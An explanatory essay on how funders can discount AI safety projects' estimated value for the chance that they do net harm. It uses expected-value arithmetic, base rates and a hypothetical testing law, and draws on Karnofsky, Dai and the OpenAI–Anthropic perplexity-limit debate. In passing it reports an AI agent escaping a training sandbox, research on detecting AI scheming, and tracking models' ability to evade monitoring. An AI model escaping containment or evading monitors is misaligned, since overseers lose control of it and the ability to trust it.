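# Discounting the estimated value of AI safety projects for the chance that they do net harm

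## What a sign error is, and how AI safety work can do net harm

AI safety work is research, policy and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, often after estimating how much good a project will do. Some projects leave the world worse off than it would have been without them. Funders can easily overlook this possibility, which makes their estimates too high. The size of the overestimate depends on how often projects of that kind do harm and how large that harm is.

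The standard tool for such estimates is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a group campaigns for a law that would make developers submit every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) for safety testing before release. If the law works as intended, the campaign is worth +100 points, on an arbitrary scale where zero is the value of the world without the campaign. With a 60% chance that the law works and a 40% chance that it changes nothing, the expected value is 0.6 × 100, or 60 points.

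A sign error is judging a project to be beneficial on balance when its net effect is harmful, or the reverse. The name refers to the plus or minus sign in front of the estimate. For a funder, the most important case is a harmful project that looked beneficial.

The sign-error base rate is the share of projects that did net harm, among comparable projects that were judged beneficial beforehand and had some effect. Suppose a funder has backed 50 campaigns that all looked good at the time, and 21 helped, 9 did net harm and 20 had no effect. The base rate is 9 out of the 30 that had an effect, or 30%. A funder who knows nothing else about the next campaign can use that figure as a starting value for p, the probability that a project does net harm, given that it has any effect.

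### No effect, a small effect and the opposite effect

A critic who predicts that mandatory testing "won't work" could mean different things. Every model might pass, so that developers release exactly what they would have released anyway. The campaign is then worth 0, and the funder has lost the money. The tests might instead catch some dangerous models and miss others, which might be worth +30. Or officials might take a pass as proof of safety and allow the release of a model that they would otherwise have held back. The funder has made a sign error only if that harm outweighs the good the tests do, making the campaign's value negative.

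A chance of having no effect reduces a project's expected value but can't make it negative, whereas a chance of doing harm can. A campaign with a 99% chance of changing nothing is still worth 1 point. But if the 40% in the example is a chance of doing 100 points of damage, the expected value drops from 60 to 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). A funder who has marked a project down because it will probably fail has not yet allowed for the possibility that it backfires.

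Those 20 points are the campaign's value ex ante, judged on what the funder knew when making the decision. Its value ex post, judged on what actually happened, is either +100 or −100. If the law backfires, the funder has made a sign error, because a project that looked beneficial did net harm. The decision was still good if the probabilities were sound. Ten such campaigns would bring, on average, six successes and four backfires, for a net gain of 200 points. So a project with a 40% chance of harm can be right to fund, at least where the harm is no larger than the benefit.

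The decision itself was bad if the evidence available at the time pointed to a 60% chance of harm and the funder wrote down 40%. In that case, the campaign's expected value was −20 from the start, however it turned out. One backfire is not enough to tell whether the funder was unlucky or careless, but a long record of similar projects might be.

### The main routes to net harm

In late 2025, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, talked about safety work backfiring in interviews with the 80,000 Hours podcast. The forum post *Quotes* collects long passages from both. Karnofsky used the example of alignment research, by which he meant detecting whether an AI is scheming against its users and stopping it. He deliberately picked a project that sounds hard to object to.

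Such research can create false assurance. When a method works reasonably well, people may conclude that the problem is closer to solved than it is and move on to other things. The problems the method leaves unsolved then get less attention than if the research had never been published.

AI safety work can also displace better work. Developers might get excited about a method that later fails and adopt it in place of one that would have worked. Karnofsky calls this "tremendous harm", and honest, competent research can cause it. The loss is much bigger than the researcher's own wasted time because it includes the work that other people dropped.

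The most familiar worry is that safety work can speed up the development of AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and made chatbots far more useful. Useful products attract money and talent, which speed up progress and leave less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Critics have raised the same concern about interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and capability tests. Concern about AI safety also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

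Political polarisation threatens advocacy more than research. Karnofsky thinks AI is unusually polarised. In parts of global health or farm animal welfare, some people want to give the cause less priority, but in AI, whatever someone is trying to do, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite". A campaign can rouse that coalition. The damage can also be petty. Karnofsky has heard many stories of people who do great safety work but have badly annoyed one particular person.

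Concentration of power is harder to judge because it can cause both the benefit and the harm. Toner said some safety advocates like having only a few leading AI developers because two firms can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a regulator to watch. But if the plan succeeds, a very small group holds an extremely powerful technology, and Toner reads history as showing that this usually goes badly for everyone else. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the right policy depends on the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, which similarly informed people put anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Someone at the high end will accept concentration as a sad necessity, while someone at the low end will think the same policy creates more risk than it removes. At least one of them has the sign of the policy's net effect wrong, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

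Measures to control AI systems might also do harm in stranger ways, by making later systems hostile to the people who run them or by mistreating systems whose interests count morally. *Quotes* adds that even a project with no known downsides may have downsides, and upsides, that nobody has discovered yet. This is one reason to want a base rate as well as a list of known downsides, since a base rate counts outcomes and so includes harms that nobody foresaw.

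### Solving the visible problems first

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) describes a way for safety research to do harm by succeeding, whereas in all the earlier cases something goes wrong along the way. Dai is a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and has long contributed to debates on AI safety.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but they may well deploy one whose problems they cannot see. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible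 is almost as good as solving it. A further list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of illegible problems, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

On this argument, the net benefit of solving a legible problem is the risk the solution removes minus the risk added by losing some months of work on everything else. If leaders do not wait for legible problems to be solved, no months are lost and the harm disappears.

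Several people who replied to Dai made this point. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a public scandal in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Others expected competitive pressure to push leaders into deploying even with a legible 20% chance of catastrophe. More recent evidence points the other way. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). An escaped agent is an unusually legible safety problem. One temporary pause at one company does not establish a general rule, but it makes it hard to claim that leaders never wait.

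Another reply was that it is suspicious to argue against a straightforwardly good change on the grounds that other people's bad responses will make it harmful. Someone in the same discussion answered that the usual case against capabilities research takes the same form, since a more capable AI also does damage only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

Dai also considered a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Less legible problems sometimes have more legible ones as prerequisites, so a researcher who wants to align future systems may have to start by aligning current ones, with something like RLHF. Dai responded by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This does not fully answer the objection, because if the skills carry over, work on legible problems has a benefit that the simple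 subtraction leaves out, and the sign of that work's value will vary from project to project.

### A current dispute about sign: limits on perplexity

In November and December 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about a proposal that could do net good or net harm. Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the same measure on another scale. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for things like solving problems and writing working code.

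In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

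Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and set out three drawbacks, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes in detail. First, labs could get under the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing their training so that the score gets worse but the model does not. Second, the score does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capability against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic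 has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, contributed to some recent incidents.

Of these drawbacks, only the push towards reinforcement learning could make the limit do net harm. If labs game the score, the limit does nothing. If they respect it but reinforcement learning keeps adding capability, the limit slows them less than its supporters hope. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that labs could game the measure but still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

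In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman described another way the limit could backfire. Labs whose training was limited would keep discovering better algorithms. If China then stole those algorithms, the pause would probably end abruptly, with a stock of unused progress ready to apply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reply raised a similar problem, that labs could use the intervening time to find better ways to train models.

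Nobody in this exchange showed that the limit would do net harm, and Kaplan did not claim it would. Kaplan's remedy was to track not only loss but also the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. To conclude from Kaplan's mechanism that the limit would do net harm, one would need to know how much reinforcement learning it would cause beyond what labs would do anyway, and whether the added danger exceeds the value of the time gained. The incidents at Anthropic are some evidence that the danger is real. For the amount of extra reinforcement learning, there is only a plausible argument from incentives.

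### How the testing campaign could backfire

Most of the same problems could affect the hypothetical campaign for mandatory testing. Each could be mild and only reduce the 100 points. The probability p covers only cases where the damage outweighs the good the tests do.

- False assurance: the tests miss a dangerous capability, and officials clear a model that they would otherwise have questioned. Open Philanthropy has warned, in a call for research proposals, that rules based on AI capabilities rely on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations are not on track for that role.
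- Earlier deployment: the tests are accurate, but they cover only problems that legislators understand. Developers fix those, pass, and release sooner, with the obscure problems untouched. This is Dai's mechanism, and better tests of the same things would not prevent it.
- Concentration of power: testing costs much the same for a small developer as for a large one. Small firms give up, and the market narrows to a few companies.
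- Polarisation: one political party adopts the campaign, the other turns against AI regulation in general, and the next government repeals the law and blocks whatever else safety advocates propose.
- Displacement: legislators pass the testing law, consider AI dealt with, and drop a stronger bill that would otherwise have gone through.
- Faster capabilities: the law pays for a large set of hard, well-designed tests, and developers use them as targets for training.

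## Choosing the starting probability of net harm

After identifying six ways the testing campaign could backfire, a funder still has to estimate how likely it is that the harm outweighs the good. A sensible starting point is the estimates that experienced people have given.

### What the published figures measure

The best-known figure comes from Karnofsky. In October 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a well-defined safety project does good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," and put the chance of doing good only just above 50%, which makes p, the probability of net harm, very nearly 0.5. He still calls AI safety a great cause to work in, because a tiny edge on something that important could be worth a lot.

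This answer is about a project's effect on the whole future, over billions of years. Over 20 to 50 years, Wiblin expected work on interpretability, alignment and security to be more like 60/40, if it had any effect. Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks, and pointed out that even handing out bed nets against malaria is close to 50/50 when judged by its impact on all future generations. Much of the gap between p = 0.4 and p = 0.49 therefore comes from the different time horizons. A funder should use the figure whose horizon matches the benefit estimate. If the 100 points for the testing campaign stand for safer models over the next few decades, 0.4 is the better match.

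Karnofsky said that most things that touch policy push the world towards either more or less centralised power. Both directions carry serious risks, so the chance of harm approaches 50%. This suggests a higher starting probability for this campaign, since mandatory testing directly involves policy.

Karnofsky was also talking about single projects. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than that, because errors partly cancel out across many projects. A funder who backs one campaign doesn't get the benefit of that averaging, so the field's good prospects are no reason to lower the campaign's estimated probability of net harm.

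Linch Zhang, a grantmaker, has similarly doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future can be more than 60% or 70% likely to turn out positive. If the remainder is all harm, p is at least 0.4 or 0.3. Zhang based this on argument, not on a count of how grants turned out. For example, a plan to persuade one senator to back one bill does good only if a long chain of assumptions holds. Zhang asked readers not to rely on the exact probabilities, and thought almost any figure from slightly above 50% to about 90% was defensible.

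In the same discussion, one participant said that most of their acquaintances in the field seemed close to 100% confident that their work was positive. Another suggested that these people were confident only that the work was positive ex ante, which is compatible with a p of 0.4.

Published figures also differ in how projects with no effect are counted. Wiblin's original question gave a 60% chance of a positive result and a 40% chance of a "neutral or harmful" one. If 30 of those 40 percentage points are neutral, harmful results make up 10 of the remaining 70, and p is 0.14. Reading the same answer as p = 0.4 would make the probability of harm nearly three times too high.

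### From a count of past cases to a probability

All of these figures are judgements. A funder who wants a firmer figure can estimate a base rate by counting how many comparable past projects did net harm. If 6 of 20 past campaigns for comparable laws did net harm, the raw share is 30%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could easily be higher or lower.

The usual way to allow for this is to start with a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) and update it on the count. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After h harmful cases out of n, the mean of the updated distribution is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 7/22, or about 0.32. This is the same as adding one harmful campaign and one helpful one to the data, which pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%.

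The full result is a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 15, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.15 and 0.52. With 20 cases, this range includes a rate of one half, though there is only a 4% chance that the rate is higher than that. With the same share of 200 cases, 60 out of 200, the range would narrow to roughly 0.24 to 0.37.

For a single decision with G and H fixed, only the average matters, because expected value falls linearly as p rises. The width of the range affects how much the estimate changes when more cases come in. If the next five campaigns all backfired, the estimate from 20 cases would rise from 0.32 to 0.44, while the estimate from 200 would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32.

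A funder who finds a uniform prior too uninformative can use a published figure instead. For example, the funder could give Wiblin's 60/40 split the weight of ten imaginary cases, six helpful and four harmful. Adding these to the 6 harmful cases out of 20 gives 10 out of 30, or 0.33, so the choice of prior barely changes the answer here.

The choice of cases can change the estimate a lot. A catalogue of famous failures is a biased sample, because whoever compiled it was looking for failures. The funder also has to decide which cases were harmful, and people still disagree about whether RLHF has done net harm, years after its invention. If four of the 14 "helpful" campaigns are similarly disputed, counting them as harmful raises the estimate from 7/22 (0.32) to 11/22 (0.5). Few past campaigns closely resemble one for mandatory testing of AI models, so a sample large enough to give a narrow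 range will include many that have little in common with it.

### Allowing for reversals still to come

A count can only reflect what people know today. A campaign that now looks helpful may look harmful once somebody notices a consequence everyone had missed, and the same could happen to the project the funder is considering.

Suppose a project is harmful with probability p on everything known so far, and one undiscovered consideration has a probability r of reversing its sign. The project can then end up harmful in two ways. It may have looked harmful already and stayed that way, with probability p(1 − r), or it may have looked helpful until the new consideration reversed it, with probability (1 − p)r. Adding these gives a new probability of harm, p′, and a little algebra puts the result in a convenient form:

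1 − 2p′ = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2r)

If p is the probability that a project does net harm, then 1 − 2p is the probability that it helps minus the probability that it harms. At 60/40, this lead is 0.2. Each further independent consideration multiplies the lead by 1 − 2r, where r is the chance that the consideration switches the project from help to harm or from harm to help. A project that looks certain to help starts with a lead of 1. Five considerations with a 10% chance each reduce the lead to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which raises the probability of net harm from 0 to about 0.34.

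Usually nobody knows how many such considerations there are. If reversals occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Only an odd number changes the sign, since two reversals cancel out. The chance of an even number minus the chance of an odd number is exp(−2λ), so for a project that otherwise looks certain to help, the probability p of net harm satisfies 1 − 2p = exp(−2λ). An average of half a reversal gives p = 0.32, one gives 0.43, and two give 0.49.

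Running the formula backwards converts the published figures into expected numbers of reversals, which are easier to argue about. For a project that now looks certain to help, Wiblin's 60/40 corresponds to expecting 0.8 reversals, and Karnofsky's 51/49 to expecting about two. Karnofsky described much the same process, saying that the more people learn about far-fetched considerations, the closer the odds come to even.

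As long as every r is below one half, the lead shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Undiscovered considerations of this kind can therefore raise p towards 0.5 but not past it. A funder needs evidence that points towards harm, not just the thought that there must be something nobody has considered, to conclude that a project is more likely to do harm than good.

For the testing campaign, the count of past cases gave p = 7/22, a lead of 0.36. Allowing for two undiscovered considerations at 10% each cuts the lead to 0.23 and raises p to 0.38, or roughly 0.4. This correction should cover only reversals that are not already in the count. If historians have spent a century arguing over the cases, the count already includes most of the reversals, and the correction would count them twice.

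The rule depends heavily on the considerations being independent. Suppose that all five of the 10% considerations apply if AI progress turns out to be very fast, and that none apply otherwise. Five reversals have the same effect as one, so p is 0.1 instead of 0.34. With four considerations, the reversals would cancel out completely and p would be 0, which is unlikely for any real set of considerations.

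The reversal rule also assumes that a reversal turns +100 into exactly −100. Real considerations are more likely to add to a project's value or subtract from it than to reverse it exactly. If the known value is +100 and the unseen considerations add a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 200, the total has a 31% chance of being negative. The expected value is still +100, because the unseen benefits and harms are equally large on average. Under the reversal rule, the same p of 0.31 would cut the expected value to 38.

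*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) lists William MacAskill and Nate Soares among the philosophers who treat unknown consequences in roughly this additive way and say that they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which way the unknowns point is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change what someone believes about the ones still undiscovered, so that they no longer balance. Given this disagreement, a funder who raises p to allow for unknown considerations should also ask how large the unknown harms and benefits might be.

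### Whether past reversals predict more

The two reversals at 10% were arbitrary, but DiGiovanni's "pessimistic induction" is an argument for expecting some such number. People trying to do good for everyone, including those in the far future, have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed the apparent sign of their work, so there are probably more to come. The name comes from a similar argument in the philosophy of science that because most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, today's probably will too.

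One of the examples is early publicity about the dangers of highly capable AI, which seemed clearly good until people noticed its part in the founding of the leading AI companies. Ben West, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, challenged the argument in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a public question-and-answer session held in July. He asked for a clear case in which people had been confident of a benefit, learned something, and became confident of a harm. DiGiovanni offered campaigns against eating beef, which seem good for animals until someone notices that people may switch to smaller animals, many more of which are needed to supply the same amount of meat.

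West was not persuaded that either case involved a surprise. Brian Tomasik had written about the problem with smaller animals in 2007. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea, and at a 2015 conference someone told West that MIRI, an early AI safety organisation, was doing net harm in this way. The people involved had misjudged a risk they knew about. West also said that effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations, and that their conferences now mostly feature more precise versions of the ideas of 2016. West admitted that this might mean only that effective altruists are bad at looking for such considerations, or that the next big surprise is still to come.

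DiGiovanni answered that people had been aware of these risks only in general terms. They knew that publicity might backfire but arguably gave this too little weight, because they had not foreseen specifically how it would happen. On this view, such cases still support the induction.

Who is right affects the extra allowance for unknown considerations, but not the base rate, which includes both kinds of harm. If most past reversals came from known risks that people took too lightly, a funder can prevent many similar ones by taking known risks more seriously, so the allowance should be small.

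The clearest examples of truly unforeseen consequences come from much longer ago. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine that medieval people trying to benefit the far future might have spread Christianity by force, because the value of science never occurred to them. Another participant in the session brought up gunpowder, which alchemists discovered while seeking immortality. West thinks such cases are weaker than they appear, because research on how long historical events have effects tends to find less persistence than one might imagine. Even at face value, the cases concern effects over centuries, so they support a high λ for someone who shares Karnofsky's horizon but are much weaker evidence about whether a testing law will look like a mistake in 2050.

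DiGiovanni concedes that the disagreement comes partly from different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries, and suggests studying forecasting methods in fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates. That might show which methods still work when surprises are common. A funder can already check how much the guess about undiscovered considerations matters. Starting from 7/22, one undiscovered consideration with a 10% chance of reversing the sign of the campaign's effect gives p = 0.35, and five such considerations give 0.44, so a fairly wide disagreement about how many there are changes p by less than 0.1. DiGiovanni would object to this exercise on the grounds that no single number is justified.

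### Updating on evidence about the project

The value of 0.4 is for a typical campaign of this kind. Evidence about a particular campaign can raise or lower it, and the new value is easiest to calculate using odds. A p of 0.4 means the odds of harm to help are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the campaign helps divided by its probability if the campaign does harm. Dividing the odds of harm by this ratio gives the new odds.

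Suppose one state has tried voluntary testing, and its officials did not treat a pass as proof of safety. If the funder thinks this result was 60% likely in a world where the national law would help and 30% likely in a world where it would do net harm, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of harm fall from 2:3 to 1:3, and p falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the officials had instead approved models without further scrutiny, and that result was twice as likely in the harmful world, the odds would have risen to 4:3 and p to 0.57.

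Much of the evidence that makes a project look strong has a ratio close to 1. An excellent team makes the campaign more likely to get its law passed, whether the law helps or backfires. Users, citations and further grants also have ratios close to 1, because they are evidence that a project has an effect, and p already assumes that it has one.

A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 would lower p from 0.25 to 0.14, but only if it is independent of the first. For example, two consultants' reports on the same state trial are not independent.

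The order of the steps also matters. The trial shows how officials behave in the short run but provides no evidence about consequences that nobody has thought of, so it should arguably change only the part of p that comes from known mechanisms. In that case, the funder should first apply the ratio of 2 to the original count of 7/22, which gives 0.19. Allowing for the two undiscovered considerations then raises p to 0.30. The shortcut of applying the ratio to 0.4 gives 0.25. With the allowance for undiscovered considerations, evidence about known mechanisms cannot bring p below 0.18, because even a project that is certain to help on all known grounds has a lead of only 0.64.

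### Checking against other informed people

One funder can do all of this alone, which is a problem if other funders have rejected the same campaign. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone, harmful projects happen too often. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits could do little harm.

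In their model, everyone estimates a project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of overestimating the project by enough to go ahead. If five people judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the chance that somebody acts is 58%. With ten people, the chance that somebody acts is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are unbiased, so the harm comes from letting the most optimistic person decide.

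The same model shows how much a funder should change p after learning what others think. Suppose that the true values of projects of this kind are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a funder estimates one project's value at +1, with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Based on that estimate alone, the chance that the project is harmful is 24%. If the funder then learns that four equally well-informed funders all made negative estimates, the chance rises to about 86%.

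A funder often won't know what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that in this case, under the same assumptions, each of two people who could act should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Where people can communicate, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value, because it depends on the middle estimate rather than the highest. The curse also applies in reverse when every member of a group has a veto. The most pessimistic person then decides, and the group will block too many good projects.

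Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main argument and adds examples such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including fear of punishment and loyalty to friends, and that another reason to defer would slow progress. But a list of admirable rebels is also a selected sample. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the successes better because they were more extreme, even if failures were more common.

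Two replies to the post are more directly relevant to p. The first was that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would do harm. A funder should give little weight to an AI company's view that mandatory testing would backfire, unless the company has reasons that are convincing regardless of who gives them. The second was that a majority can consist of many people repeating one person's opinion. Agreement is much stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually disagree.

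In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, did a check of this kind on a project similar to the testing example. Cotra wanted to fund better measurements of what large language models can do. The work was expected to speed up AI progress somewhat, but Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. To find out whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse, Cotra sent a one-page summary of the risks and benefits to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI for several years.

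Thirty of them replied. Leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, 25 thought the project was positive or leaned that way, 1 leaned negative, and 4 had no idea. Their first reactions had been less favourable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Soares, one of the four with no idea, worried that capability tests would give people a false sense of security. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought that whether the project did good or harm depended on how the money was spent. He thought fine-tuning existing models for under $1 million was probably good, but spending $5 million to train frontier models on game environments seemed bad to him.

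A critic objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the people to ask, opened the request with "I want to launch", and did not make the answers anonymous. Some of those asked might have hoped for a grant one day. The 17 people who did not answer are less of a concern, because a majority (25 out of 47) would still have been in favour even if all 17 had been against the project.

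The result is good evidence that others shared Cotra's optimism, but it does not give a value for p. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 45% and someone who puts it at 5% can both answer "positive". Respondents also rated their confidence relative to their usual confidence about disputed questions of AI strategy. Under the survey's instructions, someone who rarely goes above 55% on such questions should choose the most confident option at 55%. So the confident answers could all have come from people with a p of 0.45.

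Entering the votes into the odds formula one at a time would also be a mistake, because the respondents' errors are likely to overlap. They read the same one-page summary, work in the same small field and have been influenced by many of the same people. If each respondent were right 60% of the time and all judged independently, 25 votes against 1 would divide the odds of harm by about 17,000. For the survey as a whole, dividing the odds by 2, or perhaps 3, might be reasonable.

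Rethink Priorities' broader *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* might show how often experts disagree about whether work does net good or net harm. In October and November 2022, it asked 229 people how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and 107 responded. Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who request access, so the public page can't be used to estimate p.

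For the testing campaign, a funder could use Cotra's idea and fix its main weaknesses. Someone with no money to give out would run the survey, keep the answers anonymous, and include people who dislike AI regulation for reasons unrelated to profit. Most importantly, they would ask each respondent for the probability that the law does net harm, given that it has any effect, so that the funder could compare the answers directly with 0.25 or 0.30.

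## When harm and benefit are equally large

The simplest way to put p into an estimate is to assume that a project that backfires does as much damage as it would otherwise have done good. The project is then worth +G with probability 1 − p and −G with probability p:

expected value = (1 − p)G − pG = (1 − 2p)G

The multiplier, 1 − 2p, is the chance that the project helps minus the chance that it does harm. Each percentage point added to p takes away 2% of G, because it replaces a 1% chance of gaining G with a 1% chance of losing it. The table below shows the discount for the testing campaign, where G is 100 points. The last column shows the discount for a campaign with only a 30% chance of having any effect.

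| p | 1 − 2p | Value if the campaign has an effect | Value with a 30% chance of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With p starting at roughly 0.4, the campaign keeps a fifth of its benefit. The favourable state trial lowered p to 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the order of the steps, which raises the campaign's value to 50 or 40 points.

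### Small changes in p near one half

Raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the campaign's value from 80 points to 78, while raising it from 0.48 to 0.49 halves the value, from 4 points to 2. The campaign is worth ten times as much at Wiblin's 60/40 as at Karnofsky's 51/49, though the two sound like only slightly different degrees of doubt.

Rounding the chance of harm can greatly change a project's estimated value. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a forum post co-written by Luc Brinkman, paraphrases Karnofsky as seeing a 49% chance that his actions make things worse. Karnofsky said that the odds were worse than 51/49, which puts the chance of harm above 49%. If he meant 49.9%, the campaign is worth 0.2 points, and rounding to 49% raises that to 2 points.

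One reader of the post replied that such a small edge is very hard to measure, and that it is hard even to be sure it isn't zero or negative. A funder who estimates p by counting past projects, with the usual 95% margin of error, needs about 96 comparable cases to tell 0.40 from 0.50. Telling 0.49 from 0.50 takes about 9,600, and nobody has a record of that many comparable AI safety projects. A funder whose p is that close to 0.50 can be fairly sure that the campaign is worth much less than 100 points, but not that it is worth more than nothing.

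### When the discount changes a decision

Suppose the funder is also considering a course that teaches officials how to interpret safety tests, with a benefit of 60 points. If p is 0.4 for both projects, the campaign is worth 20 points and the course 12, so the campaign still ranks higher. The order is the same for any shared p below one half, because the discount multiplies both values by the same positive number. A funder who must spend a fixed budget on AI safety and thinks all the candidates are equally likely to backfire can therefore ignore the discount when ranking them.

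The ranking can change if p differs between projects. If p is 0.25 for the course, the course is worth 30 points and ranks above the campaign.

An equal discount also matters if the money could go elsewhere. Suppose the campaign's money could do 30 points of good in global health, and the course's money could do 5. Before any discount, the campaign is 70 points ahead of global health and the course is 55 points ahead. With a p of 0.4 for both, the campaign falls 10 points behind global health, while the course stays 7 points ahead. The discount reverses the order of the two AI projects because it applies to them and not to global health.

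Karnofsky reasoned similarly when 80,000 Hours asked whether AI was clearly the best cause to work on. He thought it probably was, but not "by orders and orders of magnitude in expectation", largely because of the uncertainty about whether the work does good or harm. If an AI project's benefit is 1,000 times that of a project distributing bed nets, a 49% chance of equally large harm reduces its expected value to 20 times that of the bed net project, and a 49.99% chance makes it worth less than the bed net project.

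That comparison gives the bed nets no discount, which is unfair if the AI project's p covers the next billion years. Over that horizon, bed nets are also close to equally likely to do net good or net harm. They have side effects too, which a comparison of main benefits leaves out. In an essay on how much charities differ, Tomasik imagines two charities that score 1,000 and 1 on their main goals. Adding three side effects, some of them negative, brings the totals to 1,030 and 7, which cuts the ratio from 1,000 to about 147. In a real example from Karnofsky, people used to tell him that anyone who understood AI would be crazy to work on GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, but he thinks its success ended up benefiting AI safety.

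### A tiny lead and a huge benefit

*Altruism Under Extreme Uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, considers an action that has a 99.9% chance of changing nothing, a 0.051% chance of helping and a 0.049% chance of doing harm. Its p, given that it has any effect, is 0.49. Its expected value is G divided by 50,000, or 160,000 lives if G is eight billion lives. Expected value requires no minimum margin of benefit over harm, so a large enough G can justify almost any gamble with a p below one half.

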